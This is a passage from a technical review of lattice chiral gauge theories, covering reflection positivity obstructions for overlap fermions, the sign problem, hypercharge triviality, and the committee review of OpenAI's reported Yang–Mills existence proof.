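for every $F$, where the brackets stand for the average over all fields. The Hilbert space then follows in three steps:

1. Each $F$ defines a state, and the inner product of two states is $(F,G)=\langle\Theta(F)\,G\rangle$. Two polynomials define the same state if their difference has length zero.
2. Because no squared length is negative, $|(F,G)|^2\le(F,F)(G,G)$. Dividing the left side by the right gives a number between 0 and 1, which can serve as a probability.
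3. Moving $F$ one time step later defines an operator $T$, the transfer matrix. Only the time between the two halves matters, so $T$ is self-adjoint and $T^2$ has no negative eigenvalues. Writing $T^2=e^{-2aH}$ gives a Hamiltonian $H$ with real energies, and in ordinary time $e^{-iHt}$ preserves probabilities.

Reflection positivity can fail even when every weight is positive. An example is a chain of spins $s_t=\pm1$ with weight $e^{\beta s_ts_{t+1}}$ for each pair of neighbors, where the average of $s_ts_{t'}$ is $(\tanh\beta)^{|t-t'|}$. Reflecting about the midpoint between $t=0$ and $t=1$ sends $F=s_1$ to $s_0$, so the squared length of this state is $\tanh\beta$, which is negative when $\beta<0$. Reflecting about the site $t=0$ instead sends $s_1$ to $s_{-1}$, and the squared length is $\tanh^2\beta$, which is never negative. To show that a theory is not reflection positive, one must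 therefore rule out every reasonable reflection.

Osterwalder, Erhard Seiler and Lüscher showed in the late 1970s that lattice gauge theory with Wilson's fermions has reflection positivity. Unlike that theory, Craig's uses overlap fermions of a single handedness and excludes inadmissible gauge fields. Michael Creutz argued in 2004 that such a restriction on the gauge fields is incompatible with a positive transfer matrix. Craig lists "reflection positivity compatible with admissibility" among the problems left for future work.

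### A left-handed overlap fermion has no local reflection

In November 2026 Lu and Shao showed that the fermions have a separate problem. They set every link variable to the identity and studied one free left-handed overlap fermion, which they call the overlap Weyl fermion, on an infinite lattice.

Kikukawa and Usui proved reflection positivity in 2010 for an overlap fermion with both left- and right-handed parts. Their reflection replaces the fermion field $\psi$ by $\bar\psi\gamma_4$ at the mirrored time. This reflection doesn't work for the left-handed part alone. The condition that selects the allowed states varies with momentum and connects different times for $\psi$ but not for $\bar\psi$, so exchanging the two fields takes allowed fields to forbidden ones.

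Could some other reflection work? Lu and Shao require it to

- be antilinear, give the identity when applied twice, and take allowed fields to allowed fields;
- respect the symmetry that multiplies $\psi$ by a phase and $\bar\psi$ by the opposite phase;
- be compatible with translations;
- be local, so that the reflected field at a point depends only exponentially weakly on fields far from its mirror image.

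No such reflection exists in two or four dimensions, and the reason is topological.

The two-dimensional argument uses the same kind of two-level system as the spin in a magnetic field. With lattice spacing 1, $\gamma_1=\sigma_1$, $\gamma_2=\sigma_2$ and $\gamma_5=\sigma_3$, the modified chirality matrix at momentum $p$ is $\hat\gamma_5(p)=n(p)\cdot\sigma$, with

$$n(p)=\frac1{\omega(p)}\bigl(-\sin p_2,\;\sin p_1,\;\cos p_1+\cos p_2-1\bigr).$$

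The positive number $\omega(p)$ makes $n$ a unit vector. An allowed state satisfies $(n\cdot\sigma)\psi=-\psi$, so each momentum has exactly one allowed state, up to a factor. This state is the ground state of a spin in a field along $n$.

Since $p_1$ and $p_2$ both repeat with period $2\pi$, the momenta form a torus, and $n$ maps this torus to a sphere. To count how often it covers the sphere, one picks a point there and adds up the momenta that map to it, with a minus sign wherever the map reverses orientation. Only $p=0$ maps to the north pole. Near it $n\approx(-p_2,\,p_1,\,1)$, which is a quarter turn and keeps the orientation, so the map covers the sphere once. The doublers all map to the south pole and give the same total:

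| Momentum $(p_1,p_2)$ | Pole | Contribution to the count |
|---|---|---:|
| $(0,0)$ | North | $+1$ |
| $(\pi,0)$ | South | $+1$ |
| $(0,\pi)$ | South | $+1$ |
| $(\pi,\pi)$ | South | $-1$ |

The curvature of the allowed states, summed over all momenta, therefore equals that of one whole sphere, which is $-2\pi$ in Lu and Shao's convention. Dividing by $2\pi$ gives the Chern number, $-1$.

Now suppose that a suitable reflection exists. The antifermion field has only one allowed component, $\bar\psi_1$, so the reflection must have the form

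$$\Theta\psi(p)=e^{ip_2}\,\bar\psi_1(p_1,-p_2)\,r(p)^T,$$

where $r(p)$ is a row of two complex numbers. Because the reflection takes allowed fields to allowed fields, the conjugate column $r(p)^\dagger$ must be an allowed state at momentum $p$. Because applying it twice gives the identity, $r(p)$ is never zero. And because it is local, $r(p)$ varies smoothly over the whole torus. The reflection would thus supply a smooth, nonzero allowed state at every momentum, which mathematicians call a nowhere-vanishing section.

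Such a state cannot exist. If it did, one could scale it to unit length and compute the curvature from the way its phase changes with momentum. Because a torus has no edge, the total curvature would then be zero instead of $-2\pi$.

An explicit formula shows what goes wrong. The vector

$$\begin{pmatrix}-(n_1-in_2)\\ 1+n_3\end{pmatrix}$$

is an allowed state and varies smoothly, but it vanishes at the south pole. A reflection built from it would erase the fermion at the three doubler momenta. Scaling the vector to unit length makes it jump at those momenta instead, and the reflection is then no longer exponentially local.

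In four dimensions there are two allowed states at each momentum, and the map goes from a four-dimensional torus to a four-dimensional sphere. It again covers the sphere once. The allowed states vary with momentum as the colors of an SU(2) doublet vary around a single instanton. A combination of the two states has four real components, and momentum also has four, so the combination can vanish at isolated points. The second Chern number, which is 1 here, fixes the signed count of these points, so there must be at least one. In four dimensions the reflection is impossible even without the second requirement, the phase symmetry. GPT-6 Astra and three Claude models assisted with this part of the proof.

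Anomaly cancellation does not remove the obstruction. When all the links are the identity, the charges have no effect, and one generation is fifteen copies of the same left-handed fermion. Their Chern numbers add up to 15, but a local reflection would require a total of zero.

The result also resolves an apparent conflict between the overlap construction and the Nielsen–Ninomiya theorem. The construction provides a single free left-handed fermion with an exact phase symmetry on a spacetime lattice. The theorem forbids such a fermion in a lattice theory that starts from a Hamiltonian, with continuous time and a grid only in space. If the construction were reflection positive, it would lead to a Hamiltonian theory that the theorem forbids.

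### How much this matters for Craig's theory

Lu and Shao proved their theorem only for free fermions. They say it "suggests" that the chiral gauge theories built on overlap fermions, including Craig's, also lack reflection positivity at finite lattice spacing. They have not proved this, but it is a reasonable expectation because the fermions in these theories become free when the gauge coupling goes to zero.

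There is also a positive result for a smaller set of observables. Kikukawa and Usui considered only polynomials in $\bar\psi$ and the ordinary left-handed component $P_-\psi$, and proved reflection positivity for these. What they left out is the component $P_+\psi$, which the overlap construction allows at short wavelengths. One cannot recover it locally from $P_-\psi$, because $P_-\psi$ vanishes at the doubler momenta. For allowed fields, however,

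$$P_+\psi=\frac a2\,D\psi ,$$

so at a fixed physical momentum this component shrinks in proportion to the lattice spacing. The topological obstruction also requires the whole momentum torus, while physics in the continuum limit involves only a small neighborhood of $p=0$, where a smooth nonzero state is easy to find. Lu and Shao therefore expect reflection positivity to return in the continuum limit.

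Lattice QCD offers a precedent, since many of the improved gauge actions that physicists use are not reflection positive, yet their results agree with experiment. Lu and Shao think the chiral theories are different because it is unclear whether anyone can simulate them. For now, the value of these theories is mostly conceptual, in showing whether a nonperturbative definition exists. For that purpose, it matters more whether the lattice theory is itself a quantum theory or only becomes one in a limit nobody has yet controlled. Lu and Shao thank Craig for discussions, but he had not posted a preprint in reply by early December.

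Overlap fermions with both handednesses have a Hilbert space, but reflection positivity also affects their exact chiral symmetry. The reflection changes Lüscher's rotation into a different symmetry of the action, so the standard construction does not turn the rotation into a unitary operator on the states. The reflection preserves the average of the two symmetries, but the charges of this average vary continuously with momentum, from $\pm1$ at $p=0$ to zero at the doublers, so they are not all whole numbers.

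### A lattice that cannot have an edge

Lu and Shao also tried to cut the two-dimensional lattice open. In an ordinary lattice theory, one can leave out the sites beyond some line. Doing this to the overlap operator breaks the Ginsparg–Wilson relation near the edge, so the chiral projector is no longer a projector. They therefore cut Wilson's operator, which connects only neighboring sites, and recomputed $\operatorname{sign}H$ from it.

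The relation then holds exactly, but locality fails. For small momentum $k$ along the edge, $H$ acquires an eigenstate localized near the edge, with eigenvalue $-\sin k$. The sign of this eigenvalue jumps as $k$ passes through zero, and this jump in momentum space makes the overlap operator between two sites on the edge fall off only as the inverse of their separation. A numerical calculation on a strip of $32\times96$ sites confirmed the slow decay along the edge, while on a closed lattice of $48\times48$ sites the decay was exponential in every direction.

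The continuum theory explains why. In two dimensions, a single left-handed fermion can move in only one direction, so when it reaches an edge, no mode can carry its energy back. This one-way flow of energy reflects a gravitational anomaly, which rules out any boundary condition. Fermions in four dimensions have no purely gravitational anomaly, so this explanation does not apply directly to the Standard Model.

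### Positivity with continuum fermions

Lu and Shao's theorem does not apply to theories that keep the fermions in the continuum. Hsu proved reflection positivity for a theory of this kind, using a modified rule for filling in the gauge field between the links.

He reflects about planes that contain lattice sites. Every plaquette then lies on one side or in a plane itself, so once the links in the planes are fixed, the weights of the two halves multiply. The admissibility condition applies to each plaquette separately, so it does not spoil this factorization.

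The fermions are harder because they respond to the continuum field. In Craig's reconstruction, the field near a dividing plane depends on links on both sides of it, so the halves are not independent. Hsu uses shorter-range averages that create a thin collar around every lattice plane. Inside a collar the field depends only on the links in that plane and does not change in the perpendicular direction. The fermion path integral over one half, with gauge field $x$, then prepares a state $\Psi_x$ on the boundary. Joining halves $x$ and $y$ gives the weight

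$$S(x,y)=c(x,y)\,(\Psi_x,\Psi_y),\qquad |c(x,y)|=1 .$$

Most of the proof deals with the phase $c$. Hsu shows that $c(x,x)=1$ and that

$$c(x,y)\,c(y,z)\,c(z,x)=1$$

for any three halves. It follows that $c(x,y)=\overline{u(x)}\,u(y)$ for some phases $u$, and one can absorb these into the states. Adding up all pairs of halves with positive weights $\nu$ then gives

$$\sum_{x,y}\nu(x)\,\nu(y)\,(\Psi_x,\Psi_y)=\Bigl\lVert\sum_x\nu(x)\,\Psi_x\Bigr\rVert^2\ge0 .$$

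The condition on three halves excludes some weights. For example, suppose each weight is multiplied by $e^{i\beta k^3}$, where $k$ is the instanton number of the joined field. Halves labeled 0, 1 and 2 join to form fields with $k=1$, $1$ and $-2$, so the product of the three phases is $e^{-6i\beta}$ instead of 1. With an ordinary theta angle, the phases are $e^{i\theta k}$ and their product is 1. The main theorem assumes zero theta, but a corollary extends it to any theta angle that multiplies the SU(5) instanton number.

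The theorem also assumes zero Yukawa couplings and does not establish whether the total integral is nonzero. Hsu does not construct the Hamiltonian.

He also hasn't proved that the modified rule describes the same physics as Craig's reconstruction. The collars take up the same fraction of the volume however fine the lattice is. If they cover a tenth of a lattice spacing on each side of every plane, a given component of the field strength vanishes in 36 per cent of spacetime and is concentrated in the rest. The field strength therefore cannot converge to that of a smooth field. Hsu argues that this should not matter at long distances, because a fermion whose wavelength spans many cells responds only to the average field, and local terms in the action can absorb the effects of shorter wavelengths.

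Liu has confirmed part of this for prescribed smooth gauge fields. As the lattice becomes finer, the phase of the fermion weight with collars still responds to changes in the field as the phase of Craig's overlap weight does. The collars change the weight's absolute value. They enlarge the logarithmic part of the Yang–Mills counterterm by a factor that Liu calculates and that depends on the collars' shape. The agreement in phase is encouraging for Craig's theory because it connects overlap fermions, at least in smooth fields, to a construction with proven reflection positivity.

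Another approach starts with a Hilbert space instead of reconstructing one. In *Lattice Hamiltonians for Chiral Gauge Theories*, Grabowska (2026) puts the chiral fermions on the boundary of a space with an extra dimension and writes down a Hamiltonian directly. In some earlier Euclidean versions, the gauge field in the extra dimension at one time depends on the boundary field at other times, so there is no transfer matrix. In the new version, it depends only on a whole-number label and the boundary field at the same time. Grabowska tested the proposal with fixed gauge fields and left the fully regulated Hamiltonian for changing fields to future work.

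## What stands between the lattice definition and simulations or a continuum theory

At a fixed lattice spacing, every prediction of Craig's theory is a ratio of two integrals over finitely many link variables. Lattice QCD predictions have the same form, and physicists routinely evaluate them by random sampling. That method fails for a chiral theory because the fermion weight is a complex number.

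### Random sampling with complex weights

Brute force is infeasible even on a tiny lattice. A lattice with two sites in each direction has 64 links, and each Standard Model link has twelve adjustable parameters: eight for the strong force, three for the weak force and one for hypercharge. Trying every combination of just two values per parameter would take $2^{768}$, or about $10^{231}$, evaluations.

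Monte Carlo methods concentrate on the fields that contribute most to the integral. The computer starts from some gauge field, proposes a small random change to one link, and compares the weights $w$ and $w'$ before and after. It always accepts the change if the weight goes up, and otherwise accepts it with probability $w'/w$. After many steps, each field appears with a frequency proportional to its weight, so a plain average over the visited fields estimates the quantum average. With $N$ independent fields, the error is proportional to $1/\sqrt N$, however many variables the integral has.

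A complex number cannot serve as a probability. The usual way around this is to write the weight as $|w|e^{i\theta}$, sample with $|w|$, and move the phase into the quantity one averages:

$$\langle O\rangle=\frac{\langle O\,e^{i\theta}\rangle_{0}}{\langle e^{i\theta}\rangle_{0}},$$

where the subscript 0 marks an average taken with the positive weight $|w|$. The formula is exact, but the denominator is usually tiny. It is the ratio of two path integrals, one with the phase and one without, and such ratios normally fall exponentially with the volume.

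As an example, suppose that every site adds an independent random angle to $\theta$, with a standard deviation of 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees. On $n$ sites the average of $e^{i\theta}$ is then $e^{-0.005n}$:

| Sites per direction | Total sites | Average phase factor | Fields needed to measure it to 10% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 256 | 0.28 | about 550 |
| 6 | 1,296 | 0.0015 | $2\times10^{7}$ |
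| 8 | 4,096 | $1.3\times10^{-9}$ | $3\times10^{19}$ |
| 16 | 65,536 | $5\times10^{-143}$ | $10^{286}$ |

This is the sign problem, which also affects QCD at high density and is one reason the interior of neutron stars is hard to calculate. Matthias Troyer and Uwe-Jens Wiese showed in 2005 that a method that efficiently solved every sign problem would also solve NP-hard problems efficiently. Their result does not rule out a solution for a particular theory, but Witten sees no straightforward Monte Carlo method for chiral fermions, and Hsu says the same of his own construction. Misumi's numerical tests avoided the problem because the average that included the phase ran over only two variables.

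How severe the problem is in the Standard Model depends on how much the phase varies per site, which the theorems do not estimate. Anomaly cancellation should help a little, because the phase starts at fifth order in the gauge field. Each site should therefore contribute an angle of roughly $g^5$ times a small number, where $g$ is the coupling at the lattice scale. But in a box of fixed physical size, the number of sites grows as $a^{-4}$ while $g$ falls only logarithmically, so finer lattices make the cancellations worse.

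The practical loss is limited for the Standard Model. The weak and hypercharge couplings are small enough at the energies of current experiments for perturbation theory to work, and ordinary lattice QCD handles the strong force. Simulations would help most with strongly coupled chiral theories, for which physicists have few other methods. Quantum computers don't need positive weights because they evolve states directly, but this requires a Hamiltonian, which a lattice theory without reflection positivity does not supply.

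### Computing the fermion weight without doublers

Witten argues that a computer could evaluate his version of the theory, however slowly. The links range over a compact, finite-dimensional space, so the path integral is computable if the fermion weight is. Filling in the gauge field between the links means solving finitely many boundary-value problems. A topologically trivial field can be extended into the fifth dimension using any path of gauge fields from zero to the given field. The path defines a field on a cylinder that vanishes at one end, and closing that end gives the required disk.

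The computer must then find the spectra of Dirac operators, for which it needs a grid, and doubling could return at this point. The charged particle on a circle, with eigenvalues $n+\alpha$, shows the danger. On a grid with an even number $N$ of points and spacing $a=2\pi/N$, the symmetric difference changes the eigenvalues to

$$\frac{\sin[a(n+\alpha)]}{a}.$$

Raising $n$ by $N/2$ reverses the sign of the eigenvalue, so the eigenvalues come in pairs $\lambda,-\lambda$. The doublers therefore cancel the eta-invariant, making it 0 for almost every $\alpha$ instead of $1-2\alpha$.

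Witten's remedy is to put the *square* of the Dirac operator on the grid. On the circle this is a second derivative, and the corresponding second difference has the eigenvalues

$$\frac{2}{a^2}\bigl(1-\cos[a(n+\alpha)]\bigr).$$

This expression is small only near zero momentum, so there are no doublers. Squaring the symmetric difference would give $\sin^2$ and keep the doublers. An eigenvector $\psi$ of the square with eigenvalue $\lambda^2$ belongs to $+\lambda$ or $-\lambda$ in the original problem, and the sign of $(\psi,D\psi)$ determines which. Eigenvectors with small $\lambda$ are smooth, so even the symmetric difference gives the right sign for them. For $\alpha=\tfrac14$ and the smooth cutoff $e^{-\delta|\lambda|}$ with $\delta=0.1$, the sum approaches 0.4998 on a fine grid, close to the exact eta-invariant of 0.5.

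If several eigenvectors share an eigenvalue, one diagonalizes $D$ in the subspace they span. The absolute value of the determinant is also not a problem, because it depends only on the squared operator in four dimensions.

The computation would be enormous. A five-dimensional grid with 24 points in each direction has about 8 million points, and with fifteen fermions of four components each, the matrix has some 480 million rows. A computer would have to calculate much of the matrix's spectrum for every gauge field, and the sign problem would remain. Still, the argument shows that the definition provides a procedure that would compute any prediction at fixed spacing to any desired accuracy.

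### What a calculation with Craig's measure would need

Computing Craig's measure current directly would quickly take too much computation as the lattice gets finer. In an appendix, Craig gives the current as a series of polynomials, with finite approximations and a way to determine the numerical coefficients. Because the current is local and follows the same rule everywhere on the lattice, it should be possible to compute the coefficients once and reuse them for every gauge field. A truncated series would in general satisfy the divergence and integrability conditions only approximately, so small violations of gauge invariance would return. Even if the series makes the phase faster to compute, the sign problem remains because the phase is still there.

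A calculation would also need a number for the admissibility threshold $\varepsilon$, and the best value is not known. Craig's proof may require a threshold much smaller than the 0.05 of Neuberger's bound, because its estimates need more than a well-defined overlap operator.

The threshold $\varepsilon$ strongly affects how much computation a simulation needs. In typical lattice QCD simulations $g$ is about 1, and so is the distance of a typical plaquette from the identity. To satisfy the condition, one could change the action to suppress short waves. If the field is smooth over $s$ lattice spacings, its plaquettes deviate from the identity by about $g/s^2$. With $g=1$, keeping this deviation within $\varepsilon=0.05$ requires $s\approx4.5$, and therefore about 400 times as many sites for the same physical volume and resolution. The factor grows as $(g/\varepsilon)^2$, so a threshold of 0.001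 would make it a million.

### Making the grid finer

Taking the continuum limit requires adjusting the couplings as the spacing $a$ shrinks, so that physical quantities such as the proton's mass stay fixed. Craig has not controlled this limit, and Hsu notes that his own estimates are not uniform as $a$ goes to zero or as the volume becomes infinite.

Admissibility might seem to be an obstacle here, since it excludes most of the fields that ordinary lattice theories include. Witten's reason for expecting no harm is that a typical plaquette deviates from the identity by only about $g$. This follows from Wilson's action, in which each plaquette costs roughly

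$$\frac{\lVert1-U(p)\rVert^2}{g^2}.$$

Random fluctuations typically raise the action by about one unit. For the strong and weak forces, asymptotic freedom makes the coupling $g$ go to zero as the lattice spacing does.

The decrease is slow, however. Extrapolating the measured couplings with the lowest-order formulas gives:

| Coupling | At 91 GeV (Z boson mass) | At $1.2\times10^{19}$ GeV (Planck energy) | Beyond |
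|---|---:|---:|---|
| Strong | 1.22 | 0.49 | Falls to zero |
| Weak | 0.65 | 0.50 | Falls to zero |
| Hypercharge | 0.36 | 0.48 | Diverges near $10^{41}$ GeV |

Even on a grid as fine as the Planck length, where gravity should become important, a typical plaquette of the strong force would be about ten times farther from the identity than Neuberger's bound allows. With Wilson's action alone, the coupling would fall to 0.05 only at an energy whose value in GeV has almost two thousand digits. The limit is therefore very far away, but this does not contradict Witten's argument, which concerns the limit itself.

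A field is admissible only if *every* plaquette passes, not just a typical one. For a small threshold, the fraction of plaquettes that fail decreases only as a tiny power of the lattice spacing $a$, while the number of plaquettes in a fixed volume grows as $a^{-4}$. Without the restriction, almost every field would therefore contain some inadmissible plaquettes at any spacing, so the restricted theory remains a different lattice theory. The two theories should still have the same continuum limit, because the restriction acts on each plaquette separately and such a local change should only shift the couplings.

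### Hypercharge and the Higgs field

Hypercharge behaves in the opposite way. Virtual charged particles screen a charge, so its effective strength is greater at short distances. A nonabelian gauge field carries charge itself, which produces a larger effect of the opposite sign, but the hypercharge field is neutral. Write $\alpha_Y=g_Y^2/4\pi$, with $g_Y$ the hypercharge coupling, and let $E_a$ be the energy that corresponds to the lattice spacing. To lowest order, the strength at the Z mass $E_Z$ is

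$$\frac1{\alpha_Y(E_Z)}=\frac1{\alpha_Y(E_a)}+\frac{41}{12\pi}\,\ln\frac{E_a}{E_Z}.$$

The first term on the right cannot be negative, so making the coupling on the lattice as strong as possible still leaves

$$\frac1{\alpha_Y(E_Z)}\ge1.09\,\ln\frac{E_a}{E_Z}.$$

The measured value of the left side is about 98. The logarithm can therefore be at most 90, which limits $E_a$ to about $10^{41}$ GeV. On a finer grid, hypercharge at ordinary distances would have to be weaker than it is in nature, and as $a$ goes to zero it would disappear. Physicists call a theory "trivial" if its only continuum limit has no interactions.

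The formula is a first approximation that fails when the coupling is strong, so it suggests triviality but does not prove it. Meinulf Göckeler and colleagues found further evidence for triviality when they simulated electromagnetism with charged fermions on a lattice. They reported in 1998 that the charge appeared to vanish in the continuum limit. Some theorists have looked for a strongly coupled theory that would give hypercharge an interacting limit, but none has been established.

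More is known about the self-interaction of scalar fields like the Higgs. In a 2021 paper, Michael Aizenman and Hugo Duminil-Copin proved that the standard four-dimensional lattice model of a self-interacting scalar field has only free continuum limits. Their theorem covers a field with one real component, whereas the Higgs field has four and also couples to gauge fields and fermions.

These other couplings, especially the top quark's, push the Higgs self-coupling down at high energies. Given the measured masses, it appears to pass through zero around $10^{10}$ or $10^{11}$ GeV and then become slightly negative. A negative self-coupling would by itself favor ever larger Higgs fields, so the lattice integral needs something else to keep it finite. Hsu's cap on the Higgs field does this at fixed spacing, but constructing a continuum theory would require either removing the cap or showing that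 it has no effect on physics at long distances.

The full Standard Model therefore probably has no interacting continuum limit in the strict sense, so a definition at finite spacing may be the best it allows, unless other physics changes the behavior of hypercharge. The lack of a continuum limit would have no practical effect, because $10^{41}$ GeV is far beyond the Planck energy, where gravity, which the theory leaves out, becomes important. A lattice with a very small but nonzero spacing could still reproduce everything that experiments measure.

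### OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof

Removing hypercharge, scalars and fermions leaves pure Yang–Mills theory, which is asymptotically free. One of the Millennium Prize problems is to prove that this theory exists in continuous four-dimensional spacetime and has a mass gap, meaning that its lightest particle has a positive mass. OpenAI proved the first part, existence.

OpenAI's models produced the written proof on 9 September and one for QCD on 18 September, then finished the formal versions on 16 October, according to 张 (2026) in *OpenAI公布数学、计算机和物理学3项新发现*. OpenAI announced a broader result, the existence of four-dimensional theories with gauge fields and fermions, including QCD and a "unified completion" of the Standard Model. Pure Yang–Mills theory is a subproblem of this. KITP's *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group* assigns the same broad task to the group Gross chairs.

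The other members of his committee are Michael Douglas, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov. Jaffe and Witten wrote the official description of the Millennium problem. On 3 November, Douglas and colleagues said they were checking only the Lean proof for pure Yang–Mills theory, to see whether its definitions and statements matched the standard ones and whether the formal version agreed with the written one.

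Meanwhile, mathematicians were pressing for publication. The committee planned to release the Lean version first and hold back the 1,147 written pages (Lausson, 2026, *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*). The Lean version appeared on 10 November (Lausson, 2026, *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI*). Two days later, *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026) reported that the committee had affirmed it.

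The committee's report of 25 November is favorable but makes two criticisms. OpenAI's initial formal theorem was "a bit too weak" to show that the theory it constructs is Yang–Mills theory. Proving only that some quantum field theory satisfies the usual axioms, for example, would not be enough, because a theory of free particles satisfies them too. The committee devised stronger tests, which the submission then passed. Douglas and colleagues also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work that the construction relies on.

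They stopped withholding material the same day. They thought a short check before release was valuable, but that the physics community should decide on such a policy openly. They included a list of the problems they already knew of with the unassessed material. The committee's approval therefore covers pure Yang–Mills theory but not yet the results with fermions.

### From pure gauge fields to the Standard Model

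Craig regards the Yang–Mills proof as the missing piece for a continuum definition. The proof removes a major doubt by showing that one can control a four-dimensional gauge theory all the way to zero lattice spacing, but it does not combine directly with Craig's theorem to give a continuum Standard Model. The pure Yang–Mills weight is positive, but Craig's fermions multiply it by a complex factor that depends on distant links. A continuum proof would have to control the average over all gauge fields with this factor included, and Liu's comparison of fermion weights covers only prescribed smooth fields. Even then, hypercharge and the Higgs field would remain a problem.

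One way to solve the hypercharge problem is to make hypercharge part of a larger nonabelian group. SU(5) with three generations of chiral fermions is asymptotically free, and Craig's theorem supplies its lattice measure. OpenAI's unassessed material includes a continuum construction of a chiral SU(5) theory, the basis for the phrase "unified completion". theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted a critic who called this description "simply fraudulent" because the construction has no Higgs field and no mechanism to break either SU(5) or the electroweak symmetry.

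If the critic has read the material correctly, the physical objection is right. In an unbroken SU(5) theory, quarks and leptons would belong to the same multiplets and interact through a single force, unlike those in nature. An existence proof for such a theory would still be a major result about chiral gauge theories, and the objection does not affect its validity. Turning the theory into the Standard Model would require additional scalar fields to break the symmetry, and their self-couplings usually grow at short distances, which could bring back the triviality problem.
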